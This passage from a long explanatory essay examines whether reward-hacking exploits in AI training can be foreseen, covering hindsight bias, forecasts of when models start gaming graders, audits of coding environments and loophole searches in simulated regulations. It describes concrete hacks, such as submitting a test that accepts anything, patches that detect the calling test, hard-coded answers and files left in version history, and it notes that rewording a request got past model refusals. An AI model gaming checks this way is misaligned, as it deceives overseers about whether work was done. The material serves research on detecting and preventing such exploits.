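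Patent law can't supply the numbers, however. Mandel argues in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the legal standard is indeterminate, partly because it doesn't define how much innovation an inventor must contribute or what the baseline of ordinary skill is. An investigator who borrows the test still has to choose a figure, such as twenty exploits in a day.

In a patent case, other people's failure to find an invention suggests that it was hard to find, if they were competent and looking for it. Failure to find an exploit is harder to interpret, because it is seldom clear whether anyone was looking.

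### "I never could have seen it coming"

Hindsight can make an exploit look either easier or harder to foresee than it was. Ofir and Mazursky argued in 1997 that a sufficiently surprising outcome reverses the usual bias, so that people say they would never have known. Pezzo suggested in 2003 that surprised people look for an explanation, and that the event starts to look predictable if they find a good one but stays surprising if they don't.

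The evidence that Roese and Vohs review supports the first half of this account. Surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. This matters for exploits because most famous ones are easy to explain. "The targets came back, so the boat went round again" takes a few seconds to understand. But few people who read about Thompson's tone-detecting circuit learn how its unconnected cells affected the output, because Thompson himself could only suggest an explanation.

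People who sort exploits into foreseeable and unforeseeable after the event may really be sorting them by how easy they are to explain. An exploit can be easy to explain but hard to foresee, just as a riddle with a one-line answer can be very hard to solve. The reverse also happens, as when an engineer correctly predicts that a system will pick up interference from other equipment but can't explain the circuit that does so.

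Responsibility can also make an event seem less foreseeable. Mark and Mellor reported in 1991 that workers who had lost their jobs in a layoff called it less foreseeable than workers who had kept theirs. This is suggestive, but workers aren't laid off at random, and those who did foresee the layoff may have found other jobs first.

Other studies, however, have found more hindsight bias among people disappointed by an outcome. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. Roese and Vohs describe a possible explanation, that the effect of disappointment depends on whether people feel in control. People who could have prevented a bad outcome may protect themselves by saying they couldn't have seen it coming, while spectators have nothing to defend and can feel clever by saying they knew.

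If this is right, the people who built a system will tend to call an exploit unforeseeable, while people who read about the failure will tend to call the same exploit obvious, even if everyone is sincere.

Roese and Vohs also describe how both tendencies could operate in one person. Working out why something went wrong makes it seem more inevitable, while wanting to protect one's self-esteem makes it seem less foreseeable. Together, these effects closely match the statement "we knew that something like this would happen, but nobody could have known it would be this". A designer might well say this after any exploit with a clear explanation, whatever he expected beforehand and whatever a reviewer could have found.

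The evidence for self-defence is weaker than the evidence for ordinary hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern in their 122 studies suggested that the bias comes mainly from how people think, rather than from what they want to believe. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Self-defence could explain why the bias is smaller after a bad outcome, but it doesn't obviously explain why it is also smaller after a good one.

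### Blind and informed reviewers at the help desk

An example with invented numbers shows how these tendencies could mislead an inquiry. Suppose the help desk company recruits 150 mail engineers and gives them all the rule for earning points and the documentation for the mail gateway. It also questions the ten people who ran the project.

| Group | What they know about the exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|
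| 50 blind reviewers | Nothing | 15 (30%) name the loop of automatic replies among their first twenty exploits |
| 50 informed reviewers | The loop happened | 40 (80%) call it obvious |
| 50 misinformed reviewers | A false story that the program split each long e-mail into five requests | 35 (70%) call the splitting obvious |
| 10 project staff | The loop happened, and they get the blame | 8 (80%) say that nobody could have named it |

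The informed reviewers think the company was careless, and the staff think it was unlucky. Both groups hold their view by a majority of four to one. But the blind reviewers' 30% shows that the loop was neither obvious nor unforeseeable. One engineer working alone would probably have missed it. If five engineers had made separate lists, the chance that at least one of them named the loop would have been 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. (In practice it would be lower, because engineers with similar training tend to miss the same things.)

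The misinformed reviewers serve the same purpose as the false endings Fischhoff gave his students. If 70% of them call a made-up exploit obvious, the fact that 80% of informed reviewers call the real one obvious is very weak evidence that it was foreseeable. Most of that 80% reflects how easily people accept any plausible exploit once they have heard of it.

The 30% and the 80% are not quite comparable, because naming an exploit is different from calling it obvious. Someone might reasonably call a loophole obvious if three engineers in ten would name it in a day. For a fairer comparison, the company could ask the informed reviewers to estimate what share of the blind reviewers named the loop. If their average guess is 65%, hindsight has added 35 points.

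### How vague predictions improve with age

The help desk director wrote that the program would find some way to cheat. Before the launch, his colleagues could have read this as a warning about almost anything, including forged customer ratings. After the loop appears, the same sentence can seem to describe it. Roese and Vohs explain that learning an outcome strengthens the information in a person's memory that fits it and leaves the rest inactive. A vague prediction fits many outcomes, so this nearly always makes it look better in hindsight.

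A prediction that comes true can also make people overrate the predictor. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, who showed people a video about a couple and asked them to guess which partner had had an affair. People who learned that they had guessed right were more likely to say that they had watched closely and had good reasons for their guess, and they rated themselves as better judges of people in general. Yet with only two possible answers, a random guess would have been right half the time. The director's odds of being right were probably even better, and after August he may believe that he understands the program.

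The company could judge the director's prediction more fairly by listing ten exploits, of which only the loop is real, and asking people who don't know which one happened to mark every exploit the prediction describes. His prediction would match all ten, so it doesn't distinguish the loop from the other nine. The accountant's warning that the program would create more requests so that it could close them might match two or three.

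### A test that hindsight cannot reach

If blind reviewers can judge whether an exploit is foreseeable before training starts, nobody needs to correct the judgments of people who already know the exploit.

1. The designers freeze the specification and the environment, and give both to the reviewers, without any results from training.
2. Each reviewer works alone for a fixed time and writes down a limited number of exploits, with the most likely first. The designers record the reviewers' experience.
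3. The designers decide how close a description must be to count as naming the type or the particular exploit.
4. They train the system, and someone who took no part in the review describes any exploit that appears.
5. Scorers compare the lists with that description, mixed in with descriptions of exploits that didn't happen, so that they can't favour the real one.

The designers should also publish the results for systems in which no exploit appeared. Otherwise, a reviewer who always predicts disaster will seem to have good foresight. The number of reviewers also matters. If 15 out of 50 name the exploit, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true share among such engineers could be anywhere from 17% to 43%. With ten reviewers, the result would be little better than anecdotal evidence.

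This test measures only what one type of reviewer can do with the information and time available, but the designers can vary those conditions and compare the results. If 5% of reviewers name an exploit from the specification and 60% name it after an hour with the environment, the designers learn that examining the environment made the exploit much easier to foresee.

Language models can't serve as blind reviewers of old cases, though they would be cheap. The boat story has appeared in so many articles and lectures that any recent model trained on web text has probably learned it. If a model is shown the rules of CoastRunners and suggests circling in the lagoon, it may be recalling the answer. Telling it to ignore the outcome wouldn't prevent this, since that instruction did little even for Fischhoff's students. Removing the game's name wouldn't either, because three reappearing targets in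 a lagoon are enough to identify it.

One way to detect this is to change the case so that the famous exploit no longer works. For example, the designers could describe a version of CoastRunners in which targets never reappear once hit. A model that still warns about the boat circling to hit them again is repeating the story instead of analysing the rules.

A model reviewing a new environment may use what it knows about the boat, the bicycle and other published exploits, since human engineers could use them too. It could be a fair reviewer if its training ended before anyone described the new exploit. But its success would show what somebody could foresee with the knowledge available at that date, not what OpenAI's team could have foreseen in 2016.

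### Reducing the bias in an inquiry

Often there were no blind reviewers, so an investigator who already knows the exploit has to judge whether it was foreseeable. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at his 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help.

Some evidence, however, suggests that warnings can reduce hindsight bias. 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) reports that, in studies of commercial cases, mock jurors showed much less bias after the defence lawyer accused the other side of wanting them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks" (people who criticize a football game the day after it was played). The same tactic failed when the question was whether an invention had been obvious.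 The invention result probably applies better to exploits, because naming an exploit is more like inventing something than like running a business.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no link between the two.

To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend making people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Across the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues reviewed, however, attempts to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects. That result combines many different techniques,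 so this one may work even if others don't.

An investigator of the help desk could write down two or three other exploits that the program might plausibly have found, and how it would have found them. The list should stay that short, because people who struggle to think of ten alternatives tend to conclude that the alternatives were far-fetched, which makes the real outcome look even more inevitable. Blind reviewers can safely write longer lists, because they don't know the outcome and so can't come to see it as more inevitable when alternatives are hard to think of.

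It may also help to say how much chance was involved. In a 1991 experiment modelled on Fischhoff's, Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie found no hindsight bias when the text attributed the outcome to chance. Stating in an incident report that the exploit appeared in two training runs out of twenty, rather than describing only those two runs, gives readers a reason to doubt that it had to happen.

Writing down a prediction may not change how predictable the result feels later. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results about as expected as those who had not, with a correlation of −0.01. Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who ran the study, suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The study did not assign researchers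 at random to register their plans, so it can't settle whether registering reduces hindsight bias. Even if it doesn't, an auditor can still read a written prediction and check whether it includes the exploit.

Designers can also use hindsight before anything has gone wrong, by imagining that a year has passed and the metric has failed completely. Each of them then writes down how it happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington reported in 1989 that people produce more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as merely possible. More reasons are not necessarily better ones, and a longer list helps only if somebody can check the items on it. But the exercise also requires a specific answer. If the director had been asked how the program cheated, rather than whether it might, he would have had to describe a method or admit that he couldn't think of one.

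## Forecasts and searches made before the exploit appears

In 2026, several groups forecast reward hacking in training runs that had not started, so hindsight could not improve their forecasts. Others searched training environments for loopholes before or during their use.

### When an exploit takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a language model in training would start to rely on a known loophole. They used reinforcement learning to train models on exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website. An answer earned half a point if it compiled and three more if it passed the tests. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the answer, run_tests(), but didn't show it, so a model could write its own. The grader then ran the model's version and awarded the three points if it passed, so a model could earn them with a wrong solution by submitting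 a test that accepted anything.

Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. The forecaster knows the recipe, which is the starting model, the order of the exercises and settings such as the learning rate. He may sample answers from the starting model and study finished runs of other recipes, but he sees nothing of the run he is forecasting. The same recipe reaches onset at different steps in different runs, so the forecast is a distribution over steps.

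Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each exercise it keeps three probabilities: that the next answer will be correct, that it will be a hack, and that it will be something else, such as an honest failure. At each step it draws as many imaginary answers as the recipe calls for and then updates the probabilities:

*S*(*t* + 1) ∝ α(*B*) ⊙ *S*(*t*) + β(*B*)

*S*(*t*) is the table of probabilities at step *t*, and *B* is the batch of answers just drawn. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∝ means rescaling so that the three probabilities for each exercise add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do. The term β adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from other exercises. (The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over several steps.)

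Suppose the probabilities for one exercise are 0.30 for a correct answer, 0.02 for a hack and 0.68 for anything else. If the last batch doubles the hacking entry and adds 0.01, the entries become 0.30, 0.05 and 0.68. Dividing by their sum, 1.03, gives a chance of a hack just under 5%, up from 2%. The next batch will probably contain more hacks, which raise that chance further.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs, with more than 19 million answers, which took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using one recipe, and then forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They repeatedly split the ten real runs of each recipe in half. They used five to check the forecast and the other five as a rival forecast, because the obvious way to learn when a recipe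 goes wrong is to try it.

The simulator's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the forecast from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes from early to late onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

A simulation fitted to a smaller model can predict onset better than real runs of the right model because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a rough guess, while the simulator can take the median of a hundred simulated runs. Both methods had zero error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never took over before training ended and such runs are counted as starting at the last step. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs. The two methods did about equally well at predicting the early end of the range, which matters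 most to someone who wants to stop in time.

Keeping runs out of the fitting is a weaker safeguard than making a forecast before the runs exist, because researchers can keep adjusting a simulator until it predicts the held-out runs well. Deng and colleagues also came closer to making an advance forecast. They simulated various orders of exercises, picked four for which the simulator predicted a late onset of hacking, and then trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. One of the ordinary orders, the common practice of putting easy exercises first, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives.

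The forecasts could easily have gone wrong, because the simplest clue, how often a model hacks before training, is a poor one. Models that hacked more often at that stage sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Early frequency was also a poor guide with a second loophole, in which the grader also accepted programs that passed only the examples printed in the question. At first, programs that passed the examples because they were roughly right were much more common than programs with the example answers hard-coded, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated.

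Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and had written rules for detecting their use. The headline error covers only the first loophole. An exploit that nobody had defined would have gone into one of the other two categories and would not have appeared in any forecast. At the help desk, the director might have used a simulator of this kind to predict that the loop of automatic replies would produce half of all closed requests by 9 August, but only after somebody had named the loop.

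### Curves for how far to push a proxy

Forecasts that leave out the exploit altogether are older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring real preferences at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold score.

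The simplest way to optimize is to sample *n* answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. As *n* grows, the chosen answers look less and less like the model's ordinary ones. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which for this method is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

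*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α and β are constants to be estimated for each proxy, unrelated to SimHack's α and β. The score rises, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

To see what this means in practice, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score |
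|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the proxy's favourite from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking it from ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so they could fairly call it "a true advance prediction". They report that their formulas predict accurately. They also found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a designer can estimate the curve for an untested size. But they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which is the one a designer can see.

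A stronger optimizer may not exploit a proxy sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence at best.

The gold score fell after its peak, so the proxies' errors must have been worse than those in the "benign" case of Goodhart's law described earlier. In that case, the errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, so the gold score keeps rising.

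Later work extended the curves to some newer training methods that learn directly from people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones.

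*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data. With *M* comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of *K*, performance grows roughly as

√min{log *M*, *K*}

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, give or take a constant, a larger budget no longer improves performance. Only more data does, and very slowly. Doubling performance requires quadrupling log *M*, so a designer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Performance levels off under this formula, whereas it eventually declines under the formula of Gao and colleagues. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

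A curve like this makes the general prediction much easier to test. It specifies how much optimization to apply and what to measure, and the prediction fails if the gold score is still rising well past the forecast peak. The help desk director could have used one to predict how much training it would take before the number of solved problems started to drop.

But the curve doesn't describe individual answers. Two reward models could have the same α and β even if one overrates flattery and the other overrates length. The 2024 work did find that smaller models rely on length, but this finding came from examining the answers. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features involved.

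### Which of fourteen tricks comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, forecast which exploit a model would use. A small language model answered mathematics problems, and a second model judged the answers. Such judges make odd mistakes. Some accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns of this sort from earlier research and gave each one a score, which they call exposure:

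exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

In their runs, the model gave 256 answers at each step. One of the judges accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems. If 4% of the model's answers are lone braces, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded braces per step. As in the earlier example of an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts, training can only strengthen what the model tries and the judge rewards.

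Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before training. A pattern took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's mistakes would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits in 2. An auditor who tests only the judge can therefore find its worst flaw and still be wrong about which flaw the model will use.

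They then wrote down predictions for ten more runs. In four, they blocked one pattern by rule, to imitate a designer who has fixed a loophole, and they correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. The other six runs each had two planted patterns, and all six predictions were right, which would happen one time in 64 if each were decided by a coin toss.

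The model originally produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for any of them to take hold in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by mixing examples into its earlier training. These examples made up about a quarter of the material in the main runs and less than 4% in the two-pattern runs. They showed that they could predict which of these known, planted patterns would take hold. Nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern that isn't on the list, because nobody knows to test the judge on it.

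The forecast also covers only the first exploit. In three of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that lost at first had replaced the winner by the end because the judge accepted it more often. A designer who watched only for the predicted exploit would have missed its replacement.

### Inspecting rewards and tests

Somebody has to examine the reward function to put an exploit on the list. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers eight sanity checks for this. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

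One of the first four is whether the reward includes hints about how to drive as well as a measure of the result. Such hints are called reward shaping, and they led the 1998 bicycle to go round in circles. Another is how much risk the reward allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing, and gets 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes on one trip in 11 then averages exactly 0, so it scores the same as a parked car. Few people would accept a driver who crashes that often, and a designer can find the problem by hand before training anything.

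A third check is whether the reward is higher for trips that people agree are better. The score in CoastRunners would have failed, since people would rather see a boat finish than circle in a lagoon, but somebody would have had to think of the circling boat first. This check only tests behaviours that the designer thinks of comparing, whereas the arithmetic on crashes tests the formula itself.

One of the warnings is that when designers adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent performs well, this can have consequences that nobody has examined. Many of the exploits described earlier were fixed this way.

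Language models can now supply the behaviours to compare. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. A model training on such a task earns its reward when its patch (a change to the code) passes the tests. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 4 the fault report, the tests and the opening lines of the correct patch, and asked for a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

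The attacker's patches passed the tests on 14 tasks. Three of these were false alarms, because the only passing patches repeated the correct fix or trivially reworded it. On the other 11 tasks, or 22.4%, a patch passed even though it behaved differently from the correct one.

The first audit also missed at least 24 tasks that could be broken. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke 28 or 29 tasks in each of three attempts and 35 in all. These counts may be too high, because a patch can behave differently and still be a legitimate fix. If we count only differences on inputs that the fault report mentions, the shares drop to 8.2% for the older model and about 22% for the newer one, which is still more than twice as much.

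The attackers described particular exploits, down to the line of code. One patch detected which test function was calling it and changed its behaviour accordingly. Another set certain security variables only for the file names used in the test. Rajan doesn't claim that training would lead a model to these same patches. But he examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an existing model, and AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of the patches judged wrong detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table, which is the same type of exploit.

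A search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a grader is sound. An AI attacker with up to an hour per task failed to exploit the graders for 61 scientific tasks. Rajan then tested 40 graders with a cruder method, damaging correct outputs in known ways and checking whether they still passed. Five graders passed outputs they should have rejected, including one that gave full marks when every requested location was "not a number". The AI attacker had tried four of those five tasks.

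Finding loopholes does not guarantee that they get closed. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours on another collection, SWE-bench Pro, and repaired or withdrew 480 of its 731 tasks. His attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. When Rajan tried automatic repair himself, an AI judge classified seven of eight tasks as fixed, but he could confirm only one by running the new tests.

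*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning project whose developers audited their environments before training but kept finding problems throughout the run. They merged 305 fixes during the run, across 114 collections of environment code. One environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official solution in the project's version history. Not all of the fixes closed loopholes, since some tasks were simply broken, such as those with blank instructions. The report omits the number of problems the first audit caught, so we can't calculate the audit's miss rate.

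Any checklist should have included some of these failures. Even a new programmer would quickly think to look for a solution left in the version history. With dozens of environments, each built by different people, checking all of them may be harder than knowing what to look for.

Closing known types of loophole seems worthwhile. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which defines six categories of exploit in advance, reports that simple precautions cut the rate of exploitation by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making the models worse at the tasks. One precaution was to remove a folder of grading data that an agent could open and copy from. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no misses among 50 unflagged ones. However, the benchmark's detection rules may not recognize a new kind of exploit, so the 87.7% figure measures how well the precautions work against exploits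 already described.

### Seventy-two sets of rules

For some regulations, there is also a record of the loopholes people later found. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings. They based 32 on real rules that regulators had amended after someone found a loophole, and they removed the amendments. Another 20 contain invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

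In each setting, a language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan in ordinary prose. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, acting as a simulator, works out which actions the plan involves, applies hidden rules about their effects, and calculates a score. Reinforcement learning then favours higher-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule against it and training continues. Each run has ten rounds of six plans.

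A judge model counted the loopholes found by comparing the plans with the amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed. A plan matched an amendment if it exploited the weakness that the amendment was meant to fix. On the historical rules, the trained model matched 61.25% of the amendments, and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one. Human annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 93.

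Most of this did not depend on training. Liu and colleagues also took sixty plans from the original model without training it at all.

| Settings | Known loopholes matched, sampling only | Known loopholes matched, with training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 historical | 53.75% | 61.25% |
| 20 with planted loopholes | 44.15% | 51.95% |
| 20 fictional | 60.60% | 52.10% |

In the fictional worlds, sampling even did better. The table suggests that the model could have listed most of these loopholes before it received any reward, although the paper's title attributes them to reward optimization.

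The historical figures are also weak evidence of what legislators could have foreseen, because the model has probably read about the amendments. In one setting, based on the American law on generic medicines, it first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court addressed in 2013, and then practices that bills before Congress would restrict. Liu and colleagues present this as the model retracing the history of reform and continuing past it, but a model that had read a few articles on drug patents could produce the same sequence.

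The fictional settings partly meet this objection, because no article describes the rules of an invented academy, and the model still found more than half of the planted loopholes there. But another language model wrote those settings around ten standard types of loophole, such as splitting one case into several to raise a count. The results therefore show that a model can recognize a known type of loophole in an unfamiliar setting, as the accountant did at the help desk.

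The judge may also have matched plans to amendments too generously. One airline plan combined buying a cheaper ticket to a farther city and getting off at the stopover, travelling with hand luggage only, comparing fuel surcharges, booking weeks in advance and browsing in private mode. The judge matched this one paragraph to nine of the ten amendments for that setting. It reads more like a list of travel tips than nine discoveries, and a plan that lists so many tactics is likely to match many amendments.

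On the historical rules, 12.8% of the model's distinct strategies matched no known amendment. These could be new loopholes, or they could be plans that would fail in reality, since the simulator simplifies the institutions it imitates and nobody tried the plans outside it. Liu and colleagues say an expert has to check any such proposal before someone acts on it.

### What a designer with a language model could have foreseen

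None of these studies ran the blind-review test on a loophole that was new to everyone. They are still relevant to who can search for loopholes and with how much effort, because a designer using a language model searches differently from one using only a notepad.

Searching for loopholes in advance now takes little effort. Rajan's first attack on 50 tasks cost $1.43. The lists can also be short. In SocioHack's historical settings, the first ten strategies from the untrained model already covered 51.56% of the amendments, and ten is within the limit of twenty suggested for the mail engineer. If a loophole would have appeared on such a list, a designer who had the model and didn't use it can't call the loophole unforeseeable, even though he didn't foresee it. His position is worse because he had predicted trouble, which gave him a reason to ask the model.

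Picking the loophole out of a list can be hard, but the designer has an advantage over a model because he knows what the rule is for. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. The accountant would have needed no help to see that the company did not want anyone to generate requests just to close them.

Whether a model lists loopholes may depend on how the designer asks. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues told them bluntly to hack a system and find a loophole, but almost never when asked to score as many points as possible. A designer who gave up after one refusal would have missed a list of loopholes that he could have had by rewording the request.

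Whether a loophole was foreseeable also depends on the date. Rajan's two attackers show that the same tests can look fairly sound with one model and badly flawed with its successor. An inquiry therefore has to establish which models the designer had at the time.

A model can search for loopholes only in the information it is given. If Layzell had given a model his scoring formula, it might well have suggested that a circuit could pick up interference, but it would have had no information about the PCs in the room. Deng and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents under test attacked an outside company, as a reason to doubt that designers can close every loophole in advance.

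The system in training may also become better at finding loopholes than any model the designer can consult. One remedy is to search with the starting version of that system, and the sampling column in the SocioHack table in effect shows the results of doing so. Training added seven and a half points to the sampling score on the historical rules. But that comparison was made after sixty plans, and Deng and colleagues' models usually produced 256 answers at every step.

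## Software vulnerabilities: predictable numbers, unknown particulars

The forecasts of reward hacking described so far cover a handful of models, so they have little track record, while computer security has a larger one. Everyone in that field expects people to find new flaws in software next year. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of emergency teams from more than 800 companies, governments and universities, publishes a forecast of the number.

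### A prediction with a number and a date

When somebody reports a security flaw, one of several hundred authorised organisations can give it an entry, known as a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. FIRST predicts how many CVEs will appear in a calendar year. For 2025 it predicted 45,505, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000, according to DRJ's *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025, Predicting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2025). FIRST counted 49,972 for the year, 28 below the top of the range.

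Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) calls this forecast "bang on", which is generous. The central forecast was 9% too low, and the article adds that the total should ideally have reached the middle of the range on New Year's Eve. But the forecast was still more accurate than assuming that 2025 would repeat the 2024 total, which would have been about 19% too low. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security software, puts the 2024 total at 40,704.

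For 2026, FIRST used a new statistical model designed to capture the range of possible outcomes. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, so each end of the interval is about a factor of two from the median. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly that the new method allows for a rise being more likely than a fall. The team had also discussed how emerging technologies might widen the range.

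If the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, which fits an interval whose ends lie a factor of 1.98 above and below the central estimate, the 2026 count had about a two in three chance of passing 50,000 and about a one in ten chance of passing 100,000. (Leverett gave 10% as the chance of passing 118,000, but a 90% interval with equal tails leaves only 5% above it.) FIRST (2026) was less careful in its announcement, stating as a certainty that 2026 would be the first year above 50,000.

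The help desk director would have been wrong only if his program had found no exploit, whereas FIRST's forecast could be too high or too low, and anyone can calculate by how much.

### How 2026 turned out

FIRST's February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 CVEs. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 from January to April, about 2% more than a third of that median. He reported this count as 46.3% above the forecast, but he took the forecast for the year to be 43,757, the sum of a monthly series. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which names Gamblin and Leverett as FIRST's forecasting team, repeats the 46% figure.

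Gamblin attributed the excess almost entirely to record-keeping. The software platform GitHub published 4,313 CVEs in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, largely because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own numbers. The count from VulnCheck, a security company that assigns numbers to flaws nobody else has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin put the share discovered by AI at less than 1%, though he expected AI to matter more in the second half of the year. His revised forecast of 65,632 assumed that organisations would keep publishing in the same way.

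The count passed that figure in September. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 by mid-month and a new forecast of 96,000 for the year. By mid-November the count had passed that forecast too. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

DefectDojo's total for 25 October was 88,770, so the count rose by about 445 a day over the following three weeks. At that pace the year would end near 119,000, slightly above FIRST's interval. Publication may have slowed since then. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), published on 4 December, puts the count 114% above the total for all of 2025, or 103,000 to 107,000 depending on which 2025 total one uses.

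The final figure will probably be near one end of the interval for the second year running. If FIRST had kept the proportions of its 2025 range, the upper bound for 2026 would have been about 65,300, and the count would have passed it in September. The wider interval, from 30,000 to 118,000, may have kept the forecast from missing, but it rules out much less.

### Reports, flaws and the one that matters

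FIRST predicts how many flaws people will report, but nobody knows how many exist. Even the number of reports depends on who counts. For August 2026, DefectDojo's figures from the US National Vulnerability Database imply 12,719 CVEs, but Google's researchers counted 10,740, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A CVE also isn't the same as a bug. Gamblin lists 176 CVEs from Mozilla for the first four months of the year, while an AI model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release.

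The count also depends on the people who process the reports. Gamblin found that only 8.1% of publications fell on weekends. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that a dip in the count often means people were on holiday or ill.

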